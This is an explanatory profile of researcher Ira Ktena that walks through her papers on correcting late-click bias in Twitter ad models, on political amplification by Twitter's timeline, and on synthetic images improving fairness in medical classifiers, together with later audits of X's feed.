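# Ira Ktena on algorithmic amplification, fairness and the ethics of AI assistants

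## Ktena's career and her 2019 study of late clicks on Twitter ads

Sofia Ira Ktena is a machine learning researcher who has spent most of her career in industry, at Twitter and then at Google DeepMind. Debates about the harms of deployed AI often concern how a model that did well in testing affects real people. Ktena has co-written research on this question, including a large study of political amplification on Twitter, a study of synthetic images in medical diagnosis and a chapter of DeepMind's report on AI assistants. An earlier paper, from 2019, is about predicting ad clicks. It shows, with simple algebra, how a model in daily use can learn something false from the way its own company records the data.

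Ktena trained in medical imaging. In her doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Computational analysis and modelling of graph-structured neuroimaging data* (2019), supervised by Daniel Rueckert, she treated the brain as a graph, with regions as the nodes and the connections between them as the edges. In part of the thesis, each node is instead a person, and the model predicts disease from that person's scans, other information about them and their links to similar people. In related work, Ktena and her colleagues used scans of 403 people with autism and 468 without, pooled from several sites, to test a way of comparing brain networks.

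From there she joined Twitter's Cortex Applied Research team in London, where she worked on real-time personalisation and on the transparency of recommendation algorithms. She later became a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Her staff profile at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) in Oxford, EIT's *Dr Ira Ktena*, gives her subjects at DeepMind as foundation models for healthcare and cell biology, generative modelling, robustness and the evaluation of large models. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks.)

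By March 2026, Ktena had moved from DeepMind to EIT, where she is a research scientist working on AI for health and medicine. Many pages still describe her as a DeepMind employee, including a 2025 speaker profile from the Hungarian Research Network, HUN-REN's *Ira Ktena*. The profile was correct at the time, and the programme of FAIMI's *2025 London symposium* (2025), a meeting on fairness in medical imaging, still listed her at DeepMind that June.

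Ktena has made few public statements of her own, and they are short. At a symposium in Budapest in May 2025, she said that generative AI could transform healthcare, provided the systems were "robust, fair, privacy-preserving, and informed by clinical expertise", as HUN-REN's *AI Symposium 2025* (2025) quotes her. The abstract of an undated lecture, University of Bamberg's *A cautionary tale of health AI development and deployment*, makes a similar case for proper validation and for spreading the benefits equally across populations. Few people who work on health AI would disagree with either statement. She also gave a talk on fairness in neuroimaging studies at an online workshop run by FAIMI, and one on interpreting model biases at the London meeting. Her record on diversity in technology is mostly practical work. She developed a six-week data science course for Code First Girls, and EIT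 mentions her mentoring. Her papers go into more detail, but they are co-authored, so no statement in them can be attributed to her alone.

### Recommender systems and stale models

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees by predicting what that user will engage with. According to the newsletter post *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, this helps people find relevant information, but critics blame it for stoking division and making people addicted to their phones. Twitter's system has changed a good deal since Ktena worked there. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company, now called X, has removed every hand-built feature. A neural network based on its Grok model now estimates relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, though the underlying task is still to predict engagement.

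An ad system does the same thing, but money is involved. Many advertisers pay only when a user clicks, so the company needs to estimate how likely a click is for every ad it might show. The click is a proxy, or measurable substitute, for whether the ad was of any interest or use to the person who saw it, which the company cannot observe.

These estimates go stale quickly. Advertisers start new campaigns, seasons change what people want, and a model fitted to last week's traffic has to cope with today's. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Twitter's answer was to train its ad models continuously on a live stream. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that in the company's internal tests even a five-minute delay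 in updating a model could do serious damage to its performance. (CTR is the click-through rate, the share of ads shown that draw a click. Ktena is the first of eight authors, all of them then at Twitter.)

Fresh data is incomplete because a user may click on an ad a minute, an hour or even a day after it appears. When an impression (one showing of an ad to one user) enters the training stream, nobody yet knows whether the user will click. Twitter could have held each record back for a while, but the model would have become outdated and the company would have had to pay to store the backlog. Instead, it immediately entered every impression as a negative, meaning "no click". If the user clicked later, it entered the same impression again as a positive. The original negative remained in the data, and Ktena and colleagues call it a fake negative.

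### What fake negatives do to the click rate

If 1,000 impressions eventually draw 100 clicks, the true click rate is 10%. The stream will contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so a model that fits these 1,100 records perfectly will estimate the click rate at 100 in 1,100, or 9.1%.

If p is the true rate and b is the biased rate in the stream, then b = p/(1 + p), so p = b/(1 − b). In the example, 0.0909 divided by 0.9091 is 0.10, the true rate. The formula never gives a probability above 1, because every positive in the stream has a matching fake negative. Even if every user clicked every ad, positives would make up only half the stream, and b = 0.5 gives p = 1.

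The error grows with the true click rate. An uncorrected model estimates a 1% rate almost correctly, but it estimates 10% as 9.1% and 50% as about 33%. It therefore most underrates the best matches between users and ads, which are the ones the system is meant to find.

### Five loss functions

Ktena and colleagues compared five loss functions. A loss function is the score that a model is trained to minimise. The baseline is log loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded outcome. Log loss treats every label as correct, including the fake negatives, which leads to the 9.1%.

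Fake negative calibration does not change the training. The model learns b, and the formula b/(1 − b) then converts each prediction into an estimate of p.

The fake negative weighted loss makes the correction during training instead, by importance weighting, a general method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Records of a kind that is under-represented in the sample count for more, and records of a kind that is over-represented count for less. Pollsters do something similar when they reach too few young people and give each young respondent more weight. For late clicks, the weight is 1 + p for a positive and (1 − p)(1 + p) for a negative. In the example, where p is 10%, 100 positives weighted at 1.1 count as 110 and 1,000 negatives weighted at 0.99 count as 990, so the click rate is 110 out of 1,100, which is 10% again.

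The weights depend on p, which the model is meant to estimate, so Ktena and colleagues substitute the model's current estimate and hold the weights fixed while computing each update. They show that the updates still move the estimate toward p, lowering it when it is too high and raising it when it is too low. As long as the estimate stays above zero, the updates stop changing it only when it equals p.

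Positive-unlabelled loss, or PU loss, treats the supposed negatives as records of unknown status. Each positive triggers a normal update towards "click" and also reverses one update towards "no click", to cancel its earlier fake negative. That correctly leaves 900 effective negatives and 100 positives. But a very flexible model can push this loss below zero, which makes it hard to optimise with neural networks and prone to overfitting.

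The delayed feedback loss is the oldest of the corrections, and the only one that uses the timing of clicks. It trains two models together, one to predict whether a click will ever come and one to predict how long it will take. An impression without a click so far may still get one later. Suppose an ad has a 10% chance of an eventual click, and four fifths of such clicks would have come by now. Then 90% of impressions will never get a click and 2% will get one later, so the missing click is only weak evidence that the user isn't interested. A practical drawback is that the method requires repeated snapshots of the data to record the delays. It also assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, with short waits common and long ones progressively rarer. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) attributes this approach to Chapelle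 and calls the assumption a strong one that may not fit real delays. On Twitter's own data, however, Ktena and colleagues found that the time to click looked exponential.

### The tests

The offline tests used logistic regression, a simple linear model long standard in advertising, and a "wide and deep" model, which combines a linear part with a four-layer neural network. The Twitter data consisted of 668 million records of video ads from four days for training and 7 million from the following day for testing. The public data, from the advertising company Criteo, recorded purchases and similar actions after a click, where delays tend to be longer.

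The main measure was relative cross entropy. Cross entropy is the average log loss on the test data, and the relative version is the percentage by which a model improves on a naive forecast that predicts the average click rate for every impression.

| Loss function | Criteo, linear | Twitter, linear | Twitter, deep | Twitter live test, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 17.26 | 5.48 | 7.81 | 7.68 |
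| Delayed feedback | 17.32 | 10.59 | 12.11 | not in the test |
| PU | 15.10 | 10.65 | 13.57 | 12.27, before it diverged |
| Fake negative weighted | 16.30 | 11.30 | 13.54 | 13.39 |
| Fake negative calibration | 17.29 | 12.41 | 13.58 | 13.37 |

The main offline result is a 3% improvement in relative cross entropy over the previous best method. That figure matches the gap between the deep model with calibration, which scored 13.58, and the linear model with the delayed feedback loss, which scored 10.59, so it combines the effects of changing the model and changing the loss. Switching to the deep model while keeping the delayed feedback loss raises the score by 1.52 points, about half the gain, and switching the loss as well adds another 1.47.

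The ranking also depended on the setting. The delayed feedback loss came top on Criteo's data with a linear model, but its lead was not statistically significant. On Twitter's data with a deep model, it was the weakest of the four corrections and beat only plain log loss. Ktena and colleagues conclude that results from linear models and small datasets don't necessarily carry over to deep models and large datasets. I would be wary of reading much into log loss's respectable score on Criteo, because it was trained there on the original dataset, without the duplicated records that PU loss and the two fake negative methods had to handle.

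The ranking also depended on the setting.

 

The PU loss had matched the best methods offline, but on live traffic it diverged after two days. The two fake negative methods did not diverge during the week-long experiment. Compared with log loss, the weighted version raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and the calibrated version by 54%, and both raised the click rate on paid ads by 23%.

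Those are large effects, but the 55% rise in revenue doesn't predict how much more Twitter would have earned. Each model served only 1% of traffic, and the experiment left advertisers' budgets out of the choice of ads. An advertiser with a fixed budget who spends it faster runs out sooner rather than spending more. Revenue also rose much more than clicks did. If the click rate rose by 23%, a further increase of about 26% must have come from showing more ads per request or from a higher price per click, and Ktena and colleagues don't separate the two.

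Ktena and her colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the timing. The corrections make up for the fake negatives once all the clicks are in, but the model receives each fake negative before the positive that offsets it. As a result, a new campaign can look worse than it is for its first few hours. They suggest weights that change with time as a next step.

### Later work on late labels

Other researchers have since found a subtler flaw. Clicked impressions enter the stream twice, so the kinds of users and ads that attract clicks are over-represented. Suppose half of 1,000 impressions have a 50% chance of a click and the other half have none. The clickable half will supply 750 of the 1,250 records, or 60%. The weighted loss assumes that this mix of features is about the same as the real one, and *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) identifies that assumption as a possible source of additional bias.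 A model flexible enough to fit every case would still predict the right probability for each, but one with limited capacity will use too much of it on the clickable cases.

Later methods have sorted the records into finer categories. The 2022 label-correction method, for instance, treats immediate positives, fake negatives, real negatives and delayed positives each differently. Researchers still use the two fake negative methods as points of comparison, including in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026). The problem seems to matter more for some datasets than for others. In *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a study of predicting purchases and other conversions, labels taken too early made a substantial difference on Criteo's public dataset but a negligible one on the private datasets.

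### Clicks, revenue and users

The 2019 paper is about predicting clicks accurately and earning more from them, not about fairness. Ktena and colleagues did not compare groups of users or examine whether the model's errors fell more heavily on some people or advertisers. They left the wider problem of biased data in recommender systems for future work.

Ktena and her co-authors recognized that revenue per request can rise just because the system shows more ads, whatever their quality. They warn that high revenue with a low click rate could hurt users and do long-term damage, so they reported the click rate alongside revenue. Both rose in the live test. But the click rate is only a proxy for ad quality, since a misleading ad can draw as many clicks as a useful one.

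## The study of political amplification on Twitter

Twitter ranked ordinary tweets much as it ranked ads, by predicted engagement. Politicians and commentators on all sides accused it of using that ranking to boost their opponents or silence their own side. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the ranking favored some political groups over others, using an experiment that Twitter had already been running for four years. The study came out as a preprint in October 2021 and in the journal *PNAS* that December.

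### A control group from 2016

Until 2016, Twitter's home timeline showed tweets from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The company then introduced a personalised timeline, in which machine learning models choose and order tweets, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. It kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological timeline to measure the new one's effects. Huszár and colleagues compared this control group with a random 4% of users with the personalised version. In June 2020 the groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, though only about 7 million of the 58 million logged in on a given day.

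Random assignment matters because people who choose a chronological timeline may differ from everyone else. The two groups' experiences still overlapped a little. Huszár and colleagues explain in their supplement that phone users in the personalised group could switch temporarily to the latest tweets, and the researchers still counted them as personalised. The control group still received algorithmic suggestions in search results, notifications and lists of accounts to follow. This overlap probably made the measured differences smaller.

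### Reach and the amplification ratio

Twitter's apps logged a tweet as seen when at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. In the study, the reach of a set of tweets is the number of users in a given group who saw at least one of them in a single day. A user who saw twenty of a party's tweets that day therefore counts only once.

The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups, after allowing for the personalised group being four times as large:

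amplification ratio = reach in the personalised group ÷ (4 × reach in the control group) − 1

Suppose 1,000 people in the control group and 6,000 in the personalised group see a party's tweets. The ratio is 6,000/4,000 − 1, or 50%, so a user with a personalised timeline is 50% more likely to see the party's tweets than a user in the control group. A ratio of 0% means that users in both groups are equally likely to see them. (The full formula adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero.)

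Personalised timelines include tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow, and people spend more time on these timelines, so almost anyone who posts could gain some reach. A positive ratio therefore doesn't by itself show favouritism. The difference between two parties' ratios is more informative than the size of either.

### Parties and news sources

The team found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They counted the legislators' own tweets, replies and quote tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020, but not plain retweets. They measured reach only within each legislator's country.

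All the major parties gained from personalisation, some by more than 200%, which means their audience more than tripled. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the UK, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. These figures compare each party with its own audience on the chronological timeline, so they don't show which party reached more people.

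Being in government doesn't explain the pattern. The British Conservatives were in power and the Canadian Conservatives were in opposition, and leaving out top government officials made little difference to the results.

In countries where far-left or far-right parties held a substantial number of seats, such as Germany, France and Spain, Twitter's algorithm generally amplified them less than it amplified moderate parties. This is evidence against the popular theory that recommender systems push people towards extremes, but it covers only tweets by elected politicians, which are a small part of the political content on Twitter.

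For news, the team studied about 100 million tweets, from any user, that linked to articles from outlets with a large US audience. They used two organisations' ratings of the outlets' political leanings, AllSides' and Ad Fontes Media's, and the results differed. With AllSides' ratings, partisan outlets gained more from the algorithm than centrist ones, and the right gained marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes' ratings, the partisan left had a distinctly small gain of 10.5%, neutral outlets also gained relatively little, and the other categories hardly differed. The two organisations largely agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to rate left-leaning ones as closer to neutral than AllSides does.

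Outlets within a category also varied a lot. AllSides' "Left" category gained 12% overall, but Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed lost 2%. The abstract correctly presents the news result as consistent with the party result, but the news result is much weaker evidence.

### Why parties differed when their members did not

Huszár and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each politician in the US, the UK and Canada. Some gained as much as 400% in reach and others lost reach, but there was no statistically significant link between a politician's ratio and their party. This doesn't contradict the main result, because reach is a count of people, and two politicians can reach the same people.

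Suppose, for example, that the two groups of users are the same size and that two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 100 users on the chronological timeline and 150 on the personalised timeline.

| | Chronological reach | Personalised reach | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician in either party | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Party A | 100 | 300 | 200% |
| Party B | 200 | 300 | 50% |

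Party A's two politicians share one audience of 100 on the chronological timeline, so the party reaches 100 people. On the personalised timeline their audiences are separate, and the party reaches 300. Party B's politicians have separate audiences on both timelines, and the party's reach grows from 200 to 300. Party A's reach therefore grows by 200% and party B's by 50%, even though no politician gained more than any other.

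Huszár and colleagues give overlapping audiences as a reason both results can hold, but they don't claim that overlap caused the actual gap. A few prominent people may also have caused it, because a party's ratio depends heavily on the members whose tweets are seen most, whereas the individual comparison gives an obscure backbencher the same weight as a party leader. The team tried to guard against this by recalculating the party ratios many times with random samples of members. A test can also miss a real link, especially when individuals vary this much.

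Which measure to use depends on the question. The party ratio is the one to use for finding out how many citizens come across a party at all. Whether party membership reduces a politician's audience is a question for the individual ratio, and the study found no sign that it does. The headline that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right is based on the party ratio.

### Limits, and Twitter's response

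Personalisation could still affect the control group indirectly. A user with a chronological timeline sees retweets by friends, who may have found the tweets through the algorithm. Standard methods for estimating a causal effect assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that assumption fails here. Huszár and colleagues expect this indirect exposure to narrow the gap between the groups, so their figures would understate the true effect, but they present this as an intuition.

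The ranking also kept changing, and Twitter used the differences between these two groups to improve the personalised timeline, so the experiment partly shaped the ranking being tested. Huszár and colleagues don't identify a cause for the gap. They mention that parties use Twitter in different ways, which might explain it, and leave the question to later research.

When Twitter published the results, it wrote in an accompanying post, "Algorithmic amplification is not problematic by default – all algorithms amplify." The company considered amplification a problem when preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. It said it needed to find the root cause before deciding what to change.

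The first part is fair, since any ranking gives some tweets more reach than others. But the distinction is hard to apply to a model that learns from interactions. If one party's tweets provoke more angry replies, and the model ranks tweets partly by their predicted number of replies, then the party's extra reach comes from both the users' anger and the company's choice to reward replies.

### Ktena's part in the work

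Ktena was one of three equal contributors, with Ferenc Huszár and Conor O'Brien. *PNAS* credits her with contributing to the design, research, analysis and writing. It lists all the Twitter authors under the company's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META, while Ktena's own biography places her in Cortex Applied Research. According to the supplement, the researchers came up with the project in November 2019, and Cortex Applied Research allocated staff time to it after a review that December. The META label probably reflects where the work sat by publication, since it also covers Huszár, who had left his full-time job at Twitter in July 2020. Ktena had also left before publication, and Twitter's post of October 2021 describes her as "now at DeepMind".

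The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* describes the study as commissioned by Twitter. According to the study's supplement, the authors alone chose the hypotheses, but colleagues influenced the scope. The public policy team objected to covering only the US and the UK, and several teams objected to relying on a single source of media ratings. Policy, legal, investor relations and communications staff had to approve the paper, and none asked for substantial changes. Outsiders can't fully check the results because Twitter offered only aggregated data.

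META also audited Twitter's image cropping, but Ktena's link to the team doesn't show that she worked on that audit. She is second of 16 authors on *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020), which accompanied a data release for a public competition. Twitter released about 160 million examples of a user being shown a tweet, roughly half of which had led to a like, reply, retweet or quote. Entrants had to predict these reactions. To protect privacy, the data included only public tweets, and Twitter removed any that their authors later deleted.

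The paper treats engagement as a proxy for quality, but Belli and colleagues point out that people may reply to a polarising tweet with inflammatory comments because they disagree with it. These replies raise the engagement figure, although the user probably did not benefit from the recommendation.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found something close to this on Twitter in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets on each user's personalised timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

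Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. Compared with the chronological tweets, the personalised ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users liked the personalised selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD).

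Ranking tweets by what users say they want has its own drawback. In the researchers' test, it reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

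### Who gained under Musk

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to look for the cause that the 2020 study had left open. They matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 similar right-leaning ones and counted how many of these users each account reached. Right-leaning accounts did better on the personalised timeline, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The number of users Musk's account reached rose from 94 of the 376 to 179.

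They then compared 2,667 accounts statistically, adjusting for how each one behaved. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets gained more, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Once they allowed for these and other factors, leaning right no longer predicted a gain.

This is the best available clue to the mechanism, but the political gap remains, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments. The evidence is also correlational, and it relies on a language model's labels for agitating tweets, which were only moderately accurate when one of the researchers checked a sample of 200. Musk's attention can't explain the 2020 result, which predates his ownership of the company. Agitating tweets might explain it, but nobody has tested that on the 2020 data.

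Efstratiou and colleagues also found that government accounts lost visibility, whereas legislators had gained it in 2020. They suggest that the different period, countries and definition of a government account could explain the discrepancy.

Other audits show that the political content of a feed depends heavily on the reader. In Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi's *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), far-left participants saw 22% more of the far-left accounts they followed than they would have without the algorithm. Only 51 participants were in this group, so the uncertainty range was wide, from 5% to 43%. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit around the 2022 US midterms, found that the algorithm affected the partisan balance of people's feeds, but that the effect was small compared with the differences between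 people who followed left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 test accounts on X instead of real users, over six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Accounts that followed one side's politicians and media saw more of that side in posts recommended from accounts they didn't follow. Accounts that followed nobody, like a new user's, saw recommendations that leaned right. A chronological timeline contains no posts from strangers, so Ye and colleagues adapted the amplification ratio to use politically balanced accounts as the baseline. Test accounts are easy to control, but these never liked or replied to anything, so they show X's default recommendations better than they show what an active user would see.

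### Effects on opinions

None of this shows whether the ranking changes anyone's mind. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

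Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved somewhat to the right on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

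The difference between the feeds may explain this result. The algorithmic feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that these accounts would stay in users' feeds even if they later switched it off. That would also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off.

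I find the basic result convincing, though it rests on about 1,200 people who had already chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed.

The finding about whom people follow suggests that studies comparing one user's algorithmic and chronological feeds may understate the algorithm's influence, because the chronological feed may already contain accounts that the user discovered through the algorithm. The 2020 study largely avoids this problem because Twitter's control group had never had a personalised timeline.

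### What still describes X

The 2020 percentages describe a ranking system that X has since replaced. The general direction has held up better, since right-leaning accounts or posts also gained in US data from February 2023, the summer of 2023 and, for new accounts, the autumn of 2024. Because these later data come from the US, they don't confirm the results for Canada, the UK and the other countries.

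It is not known whether the pattern holds under X's current ranking. The experiments on Twitter and X described above all collected their data before the company's 2025 code release. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the released code, in which Grok helps to rank, moderate and label posts. They found 13 points where the code relies on models, lists or settings that X did not release. Outsiders can see that Grok influences what people are shown, but not its instructions or how it reaches its judgements.

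## Synthetic images and fairness in medical diagnosis

At DeepMind, Ktena returned to medical images, the subject of her doctorate, and again faced distribution shift. A diagnostic model often does worse at a new hospital, where the scanners, tissue preparation and patients may differ from those in its training data. Even at the original hospital, it tends to do worse for groups that are scarce in the training data.

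In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tackled both problems by adding artificial images to the training data. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, with Ktena as the first of 12 authors. A preprint of the same title (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023) lists her and Olivia Wiles as equal contributors.

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex, age or skin tone, across which a model is meant to perform equally well. The fairness gap is the difference in performance between the groups on which the model performs best and worst. If a model detects 80% of melanomas in women and 70% in men, the gap is 10 percentage points. A model that performs equally badly for every group has no gap, so the gap means little without the overall performance.

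### How the method works

The usual defence against distribution shift is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, such as flipped, rotated or recoloured ones. It helps only if the alterations resemble the differences between the training images and those the model will be used on. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and five colleagues, including Ktena, compared such defences by training more than 85,000 models using 19 methods and six datasets. No method was always best. They advised using hand-made alterations where these match the real variation, and otherwise learning the alterations from data. The 2024 study used learned alterations.

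The team first trained a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by predicting the noise that has been added to real ones. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new image remains. Many of the training images were labelled with a diagnosis, and some with a hospital or a sensitive attribute, so the team could later generate images of, say, a woman with a particular condition. Images without a diagnosis were also useful, because the model could learn from them what this type of medical image generally looks like.

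Next, the team generated new images split equally among the values of the attribute, while keeping each disease as common as in the real data. If a dataset has 900 images of women and 100 of men, adding 1,000 synthetic images, half of each sex, raises men's share from 10% to 30%. Adding 3,000 instead raises it to 40%.

Finally, the team trained a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images, choosing the proportions that worked best on validation data.

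The theory behind this splits the data into three parts: p(y), how common each diagnosis is; p(a|y), how common each group is among people with that diagnosis; and p(x|a,y), what the images look like for a given group and diagnosis. The method corrects p(a|y). It assumes that p(x|a,y) is the same in training and in use, which is plausible if the only problem is that the training data has too few men. A new scanner changes the images, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the method will work at a new hospital, and the evidence for it there has to come from experiments.

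Ktena and her colleagues ran three sets of experiments, and the details differed more than the general description suggests:

| | Lymph node tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given to the generator | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and a sensitive attribute |
| Extra unlabelled images | Yes, from the training hospitals | No | Yes, including some from the test regions |
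| Synthetic share of the classifier's training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |

### Lymph node tissue

The simplest test used CAMELYON17, a public collection of lymph node images from five hospitals. The classifier predicted whether a small patch of tissue contained breast cancer cells. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a model can easily rely too heavily on the colours in its training data.

At a hospital absent from the training data, the best version of the method was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than a plain baseline. But the baseline was weak. It can have scored at most 67%, since a 48.5% improvement would otherwise take accuracy above 100%, and guessing would score about 50% because half of the test patches contained cancer. Colour augmentation alone produced most of the improvement. The best version, which also applied colour augmentation to the synthetic images, beat it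 by only 3.2%, which is a better estimate of what the generator added.

The preprint gives the gain over the baseline as 7.7 percentage points. That can't be the same comparison as the 48.5% figure, because the two would match only if baseline accuracy were just 16%. The preprint also contrasts with the 2021 study, in which Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes harmed performance on this same dataset, so the results evidently depend a lot on the setup.

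Synthetic images were most useful where labels were scarce. The team kept all the labelled patches from one training hospital and cut the number from two others. At the training hospitals, the method needed 1 to 10 labelled patches from those two to match the baseline's performance with 1,000. The gap between the best-served and worst-served hospitals also narrowed, by 20 percentage points according to the paper's text and 30 according to its summary table.

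### Chest X-rays

For X-rays, the team trained its models on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and tested them on 17,723 from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset. The task was to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

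On the NIH images, the average AUC was 5.2% higher than the baseline's, again in relative terms, and the gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller. In absolute terms, the gap shrank by 0.031, which implies a fall from about 0.07 to about 0.04. AUC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly improved for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

This is the least flattering of the three headline results and probably the most trustworthy. The generator had no images from the NIH, and it learned from nearly the same Stanford images as the classifiers it was meant to improve on. (It also used some X-rays with uncertain labels, which the classifiers did not.)

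The smaller sex gap is harder to explain. The team never gave this generator sex labels, so they could not have narrowed the gap by deliberately balancing men and women, which is the kind of rebalancing that motivates the method.

### Skin conditions

In dermatology, the team trained a classifier to distinguish 27 skin conditions using labelled images from Hawaii and California, and tested it on images from Australia and Colombia as well. The main measure was high-risk sensitivity, the share of cases of three skin cancers that the model correctly identifies.

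On the Australian images, sensitivity was 63.5% higher than the baseline's and the sex gap was 7.5 times smaller. On the American images, sensitivity improved by 27.3%.

All three figures come from an experiment in which the team deliberately limited the training data to at most 100 images of men, the under-represented sex. This is a reasonable way to study scarcity, but it gives the method an unusually large problem to solve. In a milder version with up to 1,000 such images, Ktena and her colleagues report that adding synthetic images slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the classifier had stopped relying on misleading cues that happened to work on familiar data.

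The 7.5-fold reduction in the gap is also smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. The paper's summary table lists it as 0.044. If that refers to the same experiment, the gap fell from about 5 percentage points to less than 1. This would still matter to patients, but the baseline model did not perform hugely worse for men.

The generator had trained on unlabelled images from both Australia and Colombia, an advantage the competing methods lacked, so the Australian test was not completely new to the system either. A clinic hoping for similar results would have to supply its own images and wait for a new generator and classifier, rather than install a finished model. This is feasible because unlabelled images are much cheaper than experts' diagnoses.

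The preprint counts urticaria, or hives, as a fourth high-risk condition, and the published paper does not. The 27.3%, 63.5% and 7.5-fold figures are still the same in both, which remains unexplained.

### Why synthetic images might help

Three dermatologists each assessed 488 synthetic images of skin conditions. They considered only half good enough to diagnose. For those, 56% of their first diagnoses matched the condition the team had asked the generator to produce, and 68% of the time one of their top three did. On real images of the same conditions, a larger group of dermatologists scored 54% and 67%.

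The similarity is encouraging, but the two tests define a correct answer differently. For a real image, the correct answer was the combined opinion of the other dermatologists who had seen it. The comparison also leaves out the half of the synthetic images that the raters couldn't diagnose, and the classifier was also trained on images of that kind.

Ktena and her colleagues suspect that synthetic images help because they are especially typical examples of a disease. According to the preprint, the training data had fewer than 50 images of melanoma, and experts were highly confident about only five of them. The generator could produce as many clear examples as the team wanted.

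They also examined the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before making a diagnosis. With synthetic training data, the features of images from different regions were 18.6% closer together than with standard augmentation, by a statistical measure of distance. This suggests that the classifier relied less on where an image came from. But similar features can't be the whole explanation, because RandAugment, a method that applies random hand-designed alterations, brought the features even closer together without improving high-risk sensitivity on the Australian images.

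The team trained each type of classifier five times and looked for people with high-risk conditions whom all five versions misclassified. Training with synthetic data left fewer such people than standard augmentation or RandAugment did, and Australian men were among those who benefited. Each method still caught some cases that the others missed, so combining them might work better than using any one alone.

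### The team's own warnings

Ktena and her colleagues present synthetic images as a supplement to collecting better data, and they want developers to test any resulting model on real images, ideally from elsewhere. A biased generator can make matters worse. It may be unable to depict a disease in a particular group, may produce the same narrow range of images each time, or may depict the disease wrongly and so train the classifier to make confident mistakes. Realistic images can also give non-experts too much faith in a system.

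The attribute labels are crude as well. The datasets record sex as male or female, which leaves out some people, and the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types is less accurate for darker skin. The Australian and Colombian datasets had no skin tone labels, a serious omission for a dermatology tool, so the team could not check whether fairness across skin tones held in new regions. Photographs also don't show other things that affect a diagnosis, such as living conditions.

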